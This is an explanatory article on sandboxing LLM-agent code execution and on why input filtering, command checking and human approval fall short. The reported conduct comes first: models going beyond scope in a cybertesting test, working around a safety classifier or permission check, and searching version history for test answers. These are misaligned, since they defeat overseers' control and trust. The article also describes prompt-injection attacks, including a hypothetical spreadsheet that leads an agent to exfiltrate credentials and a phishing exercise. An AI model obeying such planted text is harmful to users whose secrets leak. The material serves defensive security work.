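# Sandboxing code written by language model agents

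## How a language model agent comes to run code it has written

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a small piece of text) at a time. On its own it cannot open a file or visit a web page. An agent is a program built around such a model. The model outputs an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Many agents write code or shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and run them before anyone has read them. This makes agents useful for programming and data work, but an error in the model's reasoning can wipe a folder or leak a password within seconds. Sandboxing limits the damage by running the code in an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and other resources it can reach.

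The term "agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The brief's working definition is a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that people check on the system far less often than it acts, which matters a good deal for security.

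### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's machine. If the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the agent program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each available tool, a note on the current folder, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text. In this case, it returns a tool call that names the shell tool and gives a command for printing the README.

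At this point the model has only produced text, and the command has not yet run. The agent program reads the text, starts the command as a new process and collects its output. Then it appends the request and the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. According to Bolin, one turn of conversation could involve hundreds of tool calls.

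Each new prompt begins with the previous one, so text that a command printed at step three is still in the prompt at step thirty, unless the program has replaced the history with a shorter version to save space. Because the model writes commands and a separate program runs them, a defender can intervene on the text going into the model, on a command before it starts, or on what the command can reach while it runs.

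The loop in this form goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Earlier systems mostly either reasoned in writing without acting or acted without writing down any reasoning. *ReAct* starts from an agent that picks its action aₜ at time t based on a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), which holds every observation and action so far. It then enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from L, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world and brings no observation back, but it joins the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), and every later action depends on it. A wrong thought is therefore dangerous even though the program does not execute it, because the model chooses its next commands based partly on that thought.

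The experiments were modest by current standards. For question answering, Google's PaLM-540B model received a few worked examples and could take three actions: search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, combining written reasoning with actions scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for reasoning alone and 58.9% for acting alone. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the combination scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone.

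The team also read a sample of failed HotpotQA runs by hand. They put 47% of the failures down to faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful and disrupted the model's reasoning. No attacker was involved, and a bad step could at worst lead to a wrong answer because none of the three actions could do damage.

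### Code as the form of action

In 2024, language model agents usually acted by filling in a fixed format, often JSON (a plain-text notation for structured data), that named one tool and its inputs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed using Python instead in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, and called their approach CodeAct. Each action is a piece of Python code that the model writes. An interpreter runs it and returns the output or error message as the model's next observation.

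They gave four practical reasons for using code. Models have seen a great deal of it in training. Programmers have already written packages for most jobs, so nobody has to build a special tool for each one. The model can use error messages to correct its code. And because code has variables and loops, a single action can run every item on a list through a series of tools, where a JSON agent would need a separate action for each item.

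Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically required several tools, with at most ten turns per task. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of them with code, 53.7% with plain-text actions and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed fewer turns with code, an average of 5.5 compared with 7.7 for text. Code was best or tied for best for 12 of the 17 models, though several of the weaker open models could hardly do the tasks in any format. All of these models, and the exact figures, are long out of date.

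The flexibility that makes code attractive also creates the security problem. An agent with a few purpose-built tools can do only what those tools allow. If it can only search, look up and finish, it cannot delete a file, whatever mistakes it makes. An agent with a Python interpreter can do anything that Python can do on the machine where it runs.

Agents now run code for fairly mundane reasons, such as arithmetic. A model predicting tokens may get a long multiplication wrong, so the agent writes a script and runs it to get the answer, as Park explains in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*. Agents can analyse data in the same way, which also means that a table of fifty thousand rows never has to pass through the model. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that an agent developing software against tests has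 to run the code to find out whether it passes. The same guidance describes agents moving towards throwaway scripts, which they write for one small job and run immediately.

People who use such a system may not think of it as running code. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes an internal analytics tool in which an employee typed a question in ordinary English, a model turned it into Python, and the application ran the code directly. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, concluded that developers should treat generated code as untrusted, like text a stranger types into a form.

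### What the code can reach

When an agent starts a command, the operating system creates a new process for it. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, a child process receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs, the numbers that identify an account. The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses these numbers to decide which files a process may open. Because the numbers don't show who wrote a command, the kernel normally treats one written by a model the same as one typed by the account's owner.

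On a developer's laptop, that access commonly includes keys for online services, cloud credentials, tokens in project settings files, and the SSH keys that log a user in to other machines, according to NVIDIA. Ordinary file permissions don't protect these secrets from the agent's code, because they are designed to keep out other accounts. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores its own keys on Linux in a file that only the owning account can read or write, but the commands it starts run as that account, so the permissions don't stop them from reading the file. An ordinary account can usually open outgoing network connections too, so code that can read a secret can generally also send it elsewhere.

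Asking the user for permission does not limit what approved code can access. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools access anything outside the workspace, the folder where the agent is allowed to work. But Anthropic's documentation warns that a shell command the user approves "can still write anywhere your user account can" unless the user has turned on sandboxing.

Security engineers use "blast radius" to mean the most damage an action could do, given what it can reach. The blast radius of agents' actions has been growing. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The company now treats this as routine but would have rejected it outright a year earlier.

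### How a step goes wrong

A step in the agent's reasoning is compromised if it contributes to an attacker's aim or to a serious error, whatever the cause. Anthropic groups the causes by whether they start with an outside attacker, the user, or the model itself.

An outside attacker typically attacks a language model through prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. In the early cases, known as direct prompt injection, the attacker was the user, who typed something into a chatbot to override its developer's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker needs no access to the victim's computer and instead plants the text in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. The paper showed, for instance,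 that instructions on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar.

Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and its data through one channel. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered as data runs as a database command. The agent loop puts the contents of a web page in the same prompt as the user's request. Filters can remove some planted text, but not reliably all of it. Greshake and colleagues argued that letting a model process untrusted text is analogous to executing arbitrary code. If the agent has a shell, planted text can cause it to run actual commands.

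Sources differ on what counts as "direct" prompt injection. NIST uses "direct" only when the attacker is the system's primary user, while OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* applies the term "prompt injection" only to text from a third party. Anthropic uses "direct" for a case that falls between these two uses. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee pasted it into Claude Code. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt.

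One prompt tried 25 times does not give a general success rate. Still, the case is difficult for any defence that checks whether a command matches what the user wanted, because the user had asked for exactly this. The simplest way to distinguish direct from indirect injection is by whether the text arrives in the user's own message or in content the agent reads while working.

Users can also do harm without an attacker's help. Some intend to, but in more ordinary cases a user tells an agent to bypass a check they find annoying or to run a destructive command they do not understand.

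The model itself can also cause trouble. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes files still in use because they matched the word "old". They point out that a chatbot's false statement can usually be corrected, whereas an agent that acts on the same mistake may do something hard to undo. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at reaching a goal in ways nobody thought to forbid. For example, Claude models have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

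Such different causes can share one name because a limit on what code can reach works the same way for all of them. If a password is not in the sandbox, code running there cannot send it out, whether the idea came from a criminal, a careless user or the model.

### The supplier's spreadsheet

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a sales analyst asks an agent on a work laptop to chart last quarter's sales from a spreadsheet that a supplier has emailed. The agent has a shell and a Python interpreter, and it runs under the analyst's account with no sandbox. The analyst's home folder contains a credentials file for the company's cloud storage.

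The model first writes a short script that opens the spreadsheet and prints the column names and the first rows. The agent program runs the script and adds the output to the context. One cell in a notes column contains planted instructions, disguised as guidance on handling the file. They may have been written by the supplier or by someone who had broken into the supplier's email.

In its next thought, the model treats the cell's contents as part of its task. This step is compromised but has not yet caused any harm. The model then writes a second script that draws the chart, but also reads the credentials file and sends its contents to an outside address. A model might well ignore the cell on most attempts, but the attacker needs it to comply only once.

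The agent program starts the script the same way it started the first one. When the script tries to open the credentials file, the kernel checks the file's permissions and opens it because the account has access. A sandbox can refuse this kind of request. The script also connects to the outside address. It saves the chart, and the model reports that the chart is ready. The chart's sales figures are correct, so the analyst has no particular reason to look at the code.

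## Why filtering the input does not stop a harmful command

In the spreadsheet example, the trouble began when the model read a cell containing planted instructions. Input sanitisation addresses this by removing, marking or blocking suspicious text before the model reads it. Several such defences work well enough to be worth using, but they cannot guarantee that the next command is harmless, partly because of how language models process text and partly because some harmful commands don't start with planted text.

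### The comparison with SQL injection

NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack that can be reliably prevented. SQL is a language for querying databases, and the attack works when a program builds an SQL command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a customer's name. With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the name separately. The database engine interprets the command before it fills the gap, so it treats anything in the gap as a name, even if it looks like SQL.

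In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that language models have no built-in separation between commands and data. A database engine handles the two differently, so programmers can enforce the separation. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, and nothing in that step distinguishes commands from data. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden text are both simply text that affects the prediction.

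Developers can mark which part of the prompt is data, train the model to prioritise the developer's instructions, or run a detector over incoming text. David C sees these as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't have one. They make attacks harder, but there is a good chance that nothing will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

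Whether a model can ever separate instructions from data is open to dispute, because researchers are trying to build the distinction into the model itself. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) mentions one such design, ASIDE, which represents instructions and data by different sets of numbers inside the model. But the model still has to learn to act on that difference, and learned behaviour tends to hold most of the time, whereas a parameterised query separates instructions from data every time.

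David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy" instead. Security engineers use this term for a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker doesn't have. The supplier in the spreadsheet example cannot open the analyst's credentials file, but the planted cell gets the agent to open it. In ordinary software, a programmer can fix a confused deputy, for instance by making the program check whether the person behind each request has a right to the file. An agent can't reliably make that check because it can't reliably tell whose request it is carrying out, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

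On this view, developers should assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. They should put more effort into fixed limits on what the system can do than into keeping bad text out. If they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. David C worries about a repeat of the 2000s, when SQL became a core part of many websites before most of them were protected against SQL injection. Such attacks became rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

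### What clean input leaves open

Blocking known bad phrases is a weak defence because an attacker can word the same command in unlimited ways. A rule that catches one wording will miss others, including translations and commands written as polite notes about procedure. Better filters learn to recognise commands in general, but an attacker who can test text against the filter can keep rewording a command to get it through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring attacks to a defence could get them past it, even when it had looked strong against fixed sets of attacks.

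Even an input filter that recognised every dangerous command would miss many attacks, because the command need not appear in the input. The cell in the supplier's spreadsheet contained no Python, only text that looked like guidance on handling the file. The model itself wrote the script that read the credentials, after any input filter would have checked the cell. A filter on the generated code might catch the script, but that is a different defence with its own weaknesses.

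The individual actions may look innocent too. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes it a main point that actions can cause harm in combination even when the agent has permission for each of them. Opening a file and sending a web request are both routine for a coding agent, but sending a particular file to a particular address can be harmful.

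Chu also contrasts agents with a plain language model, which filters can cover because it takes one input and returns one output. An agent takes in new text at every step and may keep notes between sessions. A document from a routine web search could plant text in the agent's long-term memory that affects an unrelated task weeks later, when it looks like the agent's own notes. Anthropic has a similar concern about systems in which one agent delegates reading to another. The main agent may trust the other agent's report more than raw web text because the report came from inside the system.

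Sometimes the harmful prompt comes from the user rather than from a planted document. This happened in the phishing exercise at Anthropic, and the company thinks a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. Das and colleagues exclude this case because they trust the user and filter only what tools return.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

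A model can also misbehave without anyone misleading it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a government cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes milder cases from the company's own use. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, the model worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check to finish the user's task. No input filter could have prevented this if the input was clean.

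### Deleting instructions token by token

Many filters classify a tool output, such as an email or a web page, as a whole and stop the agent if they flag it as malicious. A false alarm can therefore stop a legitimate task. Das and colleagues tested a recent detector of this type on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks such as managing email and booking travel. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the detector stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 7% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 69% without the detector.

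CommandSans works on individual tokens instead. A small model labels each token in a tool's output according to whether it is part of an instruction to an AI. The program deletes the tokens labeled as instructions and passes on the rest. The filter doesn't have to decide whether an instruction is malicious, because it relies on the principle that data should not contain instructions to an AI. For example, if an email asks its human reader to post an application form and then tells the reader's email assistant to forward some bank statements, the filter deletes only the second request.

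To train the filter, the team had GPT-4 mark such instructions in 4,000 attack-free samples from existing collections. The filter has 279 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The team deliberately used a model that can label text but cannot follow instructions, because one that could follow them would also be open to prompt injection.

The team trained an extended version of the filter on a further 5,431 artificial tool outputs with attacks inserted. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 34.67% to 3.48% for GPT-4o and from 16.02% to 0.84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed more tasks with the filter than without it, while Gemini's completion rate was about five percentage points lower with the filter. The team also trained a similar filter to spot malicious text, which reduced GPT-4o's attack success rate only to 21.92%. Much of the gain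 therefore seems to come from giving the filter an easier task than spotting malicious text.

Das and colleagues then invited expert attackers to attack the first version of the filter. The experts had the source code of an email agent, but not the filter's trained weights, and could see which parts of their emails the filter removed. Their attacks succeeded 34.37% of the time without the filter and 2.82% with it. Some attackers broke up key words with punctuation, which the extended version learned to handle. One submission out of 360 succeeded by presenting its orders as compliance rules for third parties. The team acknowledges that a filter that looks for instructions has trouble with text like this.

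The results on another benchmark, BIPIA, are more worrying for agents that write code. The first version of CommandSans reduced attack success from 68.5% to 5.5% on questions about emails, but only from 35.5% to 35.0% on questions about code. Das and colleagues found that in the coding cases, the filter had neutralised the malicious instructions but left the malicious code that came with them. A filter that deletes every instruction to an AI would presumably also delete the legitimate instructions for AI tools that project files often contain.

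### Erasing the reasoning as well

Cleaning everything the agent reads takes time and may remove something useful. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, instead wait until the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message, writing a file or executing a command. They then estimate which part of the context led to it. For an action Y and a piece of context X, the influence of X is

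Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

where C is the whole context and P is the probability that the model chooses Y. If the action becomes much less likely without the user's request, the request was driving it. In a successful injection, the request has little influence on the action and some outside text has a lot.

CausalArmor divides each score by the number of tokens in the action. It then flags any outside text whose score is greater than the user's score minus a margin τ. At τ = 0, it flags text that has more influence than the user's request, and raising τ makes it flag more. Since commercial models often don't reveal the probabilities needed, a smaller open model calculates them.

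When CausalArmor flags a text, another model rewrites it to remove the planted instructions. CausalArmor also erases the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the text, leaving a placeholder, and the agent chooses its action again. Erasing the reasoning matters because, as in ReAct, an agent's thoughts remain in its context. By the time the agent in the spreadsheet example proposes its second script, the context holds both the planted cell and the agent's thought that the task involves the credentials file. If CausalArmor cleaned only the cell, the model might write the same script again because of that thought. Averaged across the experiments, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time when the reasoning was erased and 1.75% of the time when it was not.

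CausalArmor also did well against an attacker that adapts. In a test called DoomArena, an attacking model follows a shop assistant's conversation with a customer and plants tailored text in the product catalogue. These attacks succeeded 88.87% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro with no defence, and 3.65% of the time with CausalArmor. Without an attack, CausalArmor reduced the share of tasks completed from 73.57% to 70.96% and made the agent take 38% longer.

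Kim and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability that the agent carries out a malicious action at any point in T steps:

Pr(attack succeeds) ≤ T · M · exp(−(β + γ))

Here M is the number of malicious actions available. The margin β is how strongly the model prefers the right action when it sees no outside text, and γ is how much more the cleaned text supports the right action than a malicious one. Both are differences in log probability. The limit shrinks quickly as the margins grow, but it is useful only when they are fairly large. With 100 steps and ten malicious actions, β + γ must exceed about 6.9 to bring the limit below 1.

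The proof also assumes that both margins are positive, meaning that the model behaves well when left alone and that the cleaning works. These are the two things most in doubt. For an agent with a shell, M is hard to define because a single tool can carry out endless harmful commands. CausalArmor would probably not flag the phishing prompt, since it was the user's request that led to the action. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker might spread the influence over several texts so that none stands out. They advise against relying on the method alone and recommend giving tools as few privileges as possible.

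### How often attacks get through

Developers also train models to resist planted instructions, and the lowest published attack success rates are now very low, at least for known attacks. For Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, the security company Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. After 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. However, people had devised these attacks against other models, and none of the attacks adapted to the model under test.

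The results are different when attackers adapt. Gray Swan's attacking program, Shade, practises on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then makes 200 attempts at each scenario against a new one. Anthropic found that the latest version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios at least once. Anthropic then switched on its probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The success rate per attempt fell to 12.80%, but Shade still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios.

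Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, because a real attacker usually cannot practise on the exact target and risks detection with each attempt. Fable 5.1's safeguards pass requests that look like cybersecurity work to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in this test was against Opus 4.8. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the requests passed to Opus 4.8 may have contained the more aggressive attacks, and in practice users get both models.

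Other models have similar gaps. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on office work from the security company PromptArmor, includes attacks that succeeded against leading models from every provider.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can often try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

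1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 100, the formula gives about 9.5%. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports a success rate of roughly 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Rounding alone could explain the difference, since a true rate of 0.057% would round to 0.1% and give about 5.5%. But results from an earlier version of Shade, which also made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, clearly show that attempts are not independent. The third column below applies the formula to the success rates Anthropic measured without probes.

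| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, by the formula | Scenarios broken in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | about 18 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

The formula uses one value of p for every target, but some targets are much easier to break than others. Suppose nine targets in ten are immune and each attempt on the tenth succeeds 1% of the time. The average success rate is 0.1%, as before. A hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of breaking the weak target and no chance of breaking the others, so the overall figure is 6.3% rather than 9.5%. If the attacker learns nothing between attempts, this variation can only lower the overall figure below the formula's prediction.

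An attacker who can see why one attempt failed can improve the next, so the chance of success may rise over repeated attempts, and a low success rate on first attempts is then poor evidence about the hundredth. Even so, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds can be far lower than it would be if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would give a 98% chance of at least one success after only 20 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6% after 200. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

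The attacker can also spread attempts across many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If an agent reads each copy and has a 0.1% chance of complying, the attack will succeed once on average.

### Likelihood and damage

According to Anthropic, the risk of deploying an agent depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate. Input filters and better training make failure less likely, but people tend to give more capable agents more access, which increases the potential damage. If a new model is a tenth as likely to be fooled but has access to systems where a failure would do a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage is ten times higher.

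The other way to lower the risk is to limit the damage. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the environment would have worked in the phishing exercise, namely blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach. In the sales analyst example, too, a filter that caught 99 planted cells out of 100 would still let one through to an agent that can open the file holding the keys to the company's cloud storage. If the agent could not open that file, the planted cell could still spoil the chart or leak the sales figures, but it could not leak the keys.

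## Why checking each command before it runs is not enough

Command checking inspects generated code before the agent program runs it, so it could catch the second script in the spreadsheet example. The checker can be a set of fixed rules, a person or a second model. All three stop some harmful commands and make an agent without a sandbox safer. But the checker has to judge from a command's text what the command will do, and often also whether the user would want it, and the text may not contain enough information to tell.

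### Fixed rules

The simplest check searches the generated code for banned words, such as the name of the Python module that runs shell commands, and rejects the code if it finds any. A stricter version allows only functions on an approved list. Some developers go further and run the code in a restricted Python interpreter, from which they have removed functions such as those for opening files. These methods are fast, use almost no computing power and always give the same result for the same code.

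Filters that check commands before they run miss harm mainly because they examine how the code is written, and there are endless ways to write code that does the same thing. For example, code can assemble the name of a forbidden function while it is running, so the name never appears in the text that the filter searched. A rule that permits a data analysis library may also permit much more than its author intended, because the library loads many other modules and Python code can often reach them through it.

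A common gap in checking shell commands is that a permitted program can start another one. A developer who lets an agent run a project's tests also lets it run whatever code the test files contain, and the agent can usually edit those files. NVIDIA calls this "indirection" and points out that once a command has started its own process, the agent program can't monitor or control what that process does. Restrictions enforced by the operating system cover these processes too, however they started.

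Tighter rules close some of these gaps but also block useful work. The script that stole the analyst's credentials opened a file and made a web request. A filter that banned web requests might have caught it, but would also have blocked a script that fetched exchange rates for the same chart.

### The limit set by Rice's theorem

Better tools analyse what code would do instead of searching it for words, but there is a mathematical limit to their accuracy. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem applies to all general-purpose programming languages, including Python.

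No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever send out the credentials file. Suppose one could. For any program q that only does calculations, we can write a program p that runs q and then sends the file. Program p sends the file if and only if q eventually finishes, so we could use the checker on p to find out whether q finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

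Telling the checker exactly what to look for doesn't help. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem that covers both tools that infer facts about a program and tools that only check a proposed fact.

However, the theorem only rules out a checker that is right about every program. A checker can still block every harmful program if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones too. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, describes three ways around the theorem. Developers can use a less powerful language, build the desired property into the language so that every valid program has it, or let the checker return "don't know". An agent that treats "don't know" as a rejection will be safe, but it may reject a lot of useful code. The commentary gives the example of an analysis that produces 1,000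 warnings, only ten of which are real bugs.

NVIDIA's red team recommends that an application identify the intended action from the model's output and match it to a fixed set of permitted functions, which is similar to giving the model a less powerful language. If the application must run generated code, the team recommends running it in an isolated sandbox. A fixed set of functions suits an application that does only a few tasks, but it would make a coding agent much less useful.

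Most filters fail for more ordinary reasons than Rice's theorem, often on programs a few lines long. But the theorem means that no series of patches will produce a filter that stops all harmful Python and lets all harmless Python through.

### The PandasAI case

The internal analytics tool that NVIDIA's red team examined used an open-source library called PandasAI to generate and run code. PandasAI filtered the code before running it. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), the library's defences included blocking certain imports, allowlists, and protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. NVIDIA's researchers got past these defences, partly because the code could call functions in modules that the trusted libraries had imported.

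According to NVIDIA's timeline, an outside researcher first reported a problem publicly on 29 April 2023. NVIDIA reported further problems to PandasAI's maintainers on 27 June 2024, and on 16 July they released a fix for the attack NVIDIA had demonstrated. In October, NVIDIA brought in the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers disclose security flaws. PandasAI confirmed on 20 November that its fix stopped the original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent a new demonstration that still worked.

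On 11 February 2025, almost 22 months after the first public report, the flaw received an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2024-12366. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2024-12366* (2025).

The maintainers responded with more checks and a sandbox. The checks include a setting with three levels of security and an "Advanced Security Agent" that uses a language model to judge whether code is safe. NVIDIA considers these checks useful but still open to bypasses. The sandbox, which was already available when the CERT Coordination Center published its note, doesn't depend on recognising bad code. PandasAI's *Code Execution and Sandbox Environment* describes it as a Docker container (an isolated environment with its own files) that has no network access. Harmful code can still run there and give the user a wrong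 answer, but it can't send the data to an outside server.

Developers have to install PandasAI's sandbox separately and turn it on. PandasAI strongly recommends it for public-facing applications, sensitive data and production use, which probably covers most of the likely targets for an attack.

### Similar flaws in other software

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, looked for flaws of this kind across 230 open-source AI components. Five security researchers reviewed 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities and found 41 that an attacker could exploit only through a language model. The paper uses the name LiLCVE for these 41 together with 75 related flaws that need no model.

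In 20 of the 41 flaws, the software ran code or expressions that a model had generated. Another seven involved generated database queries, seven involved tools or actions that the model chose, and the last seven involved unsafe display or processing of the model's output. These flaws make up a tiny share of the recorded vulnerabilities, but just over half of them (51.2%) were rated "critical".

Ma and colleagues then had AI repair tools try to fix the 41 flaws. They paired five tools with four models, and counted a fix as successful only if it blocked every test attack and kept the software's normal functions working. The 20 pairings fixed 25.8% of the flaws on average, and the best pairing fixed 22. On average, 72.3% of the failed patches either blocked every attack but broke a normal function, or kept the normal functions working but left some attack open. Today's strongest models would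 probably do better than the ones in the study, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-Codex.

One failed patch was for LlamaIndex, a library that ran SQL written by a model. An attacker could get the model to write a query that created files on the machine. The repair tool added a filter for dangerous keywords, which also rejected harmless queries containing a name such as "attach". The library's developers had instead used a database engine feature that blocks the dangerous action itself, however the query is worded. This approach is much closer to a sandbox than to a filter, and it let ordinary queries through.

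### Approval by a person

Fixed rules usually can't detect that a command makes no sense for the task, but a person can. Claude Code originally relied on its users for this. It could read files freely but asked before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were developers, who could read a shell command and judge the risk.

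Within weeks, the company saw signs of approval fatigue. Its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The approval rate had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. But when "approve" is the right answer nearly every time, people learn to click it without reading, a process called habituation.

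Anthropic tested the effect on 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, and those who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time.

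The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default. I expect real users to do somewhat better than 13.6%, but habituation would explain the drop over a session, and I doubt real users are immune to it.

People seem to be more careful when a decision is less routine. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

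Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge a command. For example, a user who is asked to approve running a script called chart.py has to open the file to find out what it does. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee had pasted in the harmful request and might well have approved the commands that followed.

Many users also turn off some of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, while another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside its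 sandbox.

NVIDIA advises that agent programs never store approvals for actions outside the sandbox's normal limits. For example, a user might have a good reason to let an agent change the file that runs whenever a terminal opens. If the program remembers that approval, text planted by an attacker could later get the agent to add harmful code to the same file without the user seeing another approval prompt.

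Asking for approval every time produces more prompts, so users become more habituated to them. NVIDIA's approach is to make prompts rare. The agent can work freely inside its workspace, except on protected configuration files, and a company-wide list blocks the most dangerous actions even if the user would approve them. The user is asked only about the unusual cases that remain. This seems right to me, but it only works if something other than the user already limits what ordinary commands can do.

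### Approval by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to check commands in place of the user. The model doesn't get tired, and it can read a whole script in a moment. By November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

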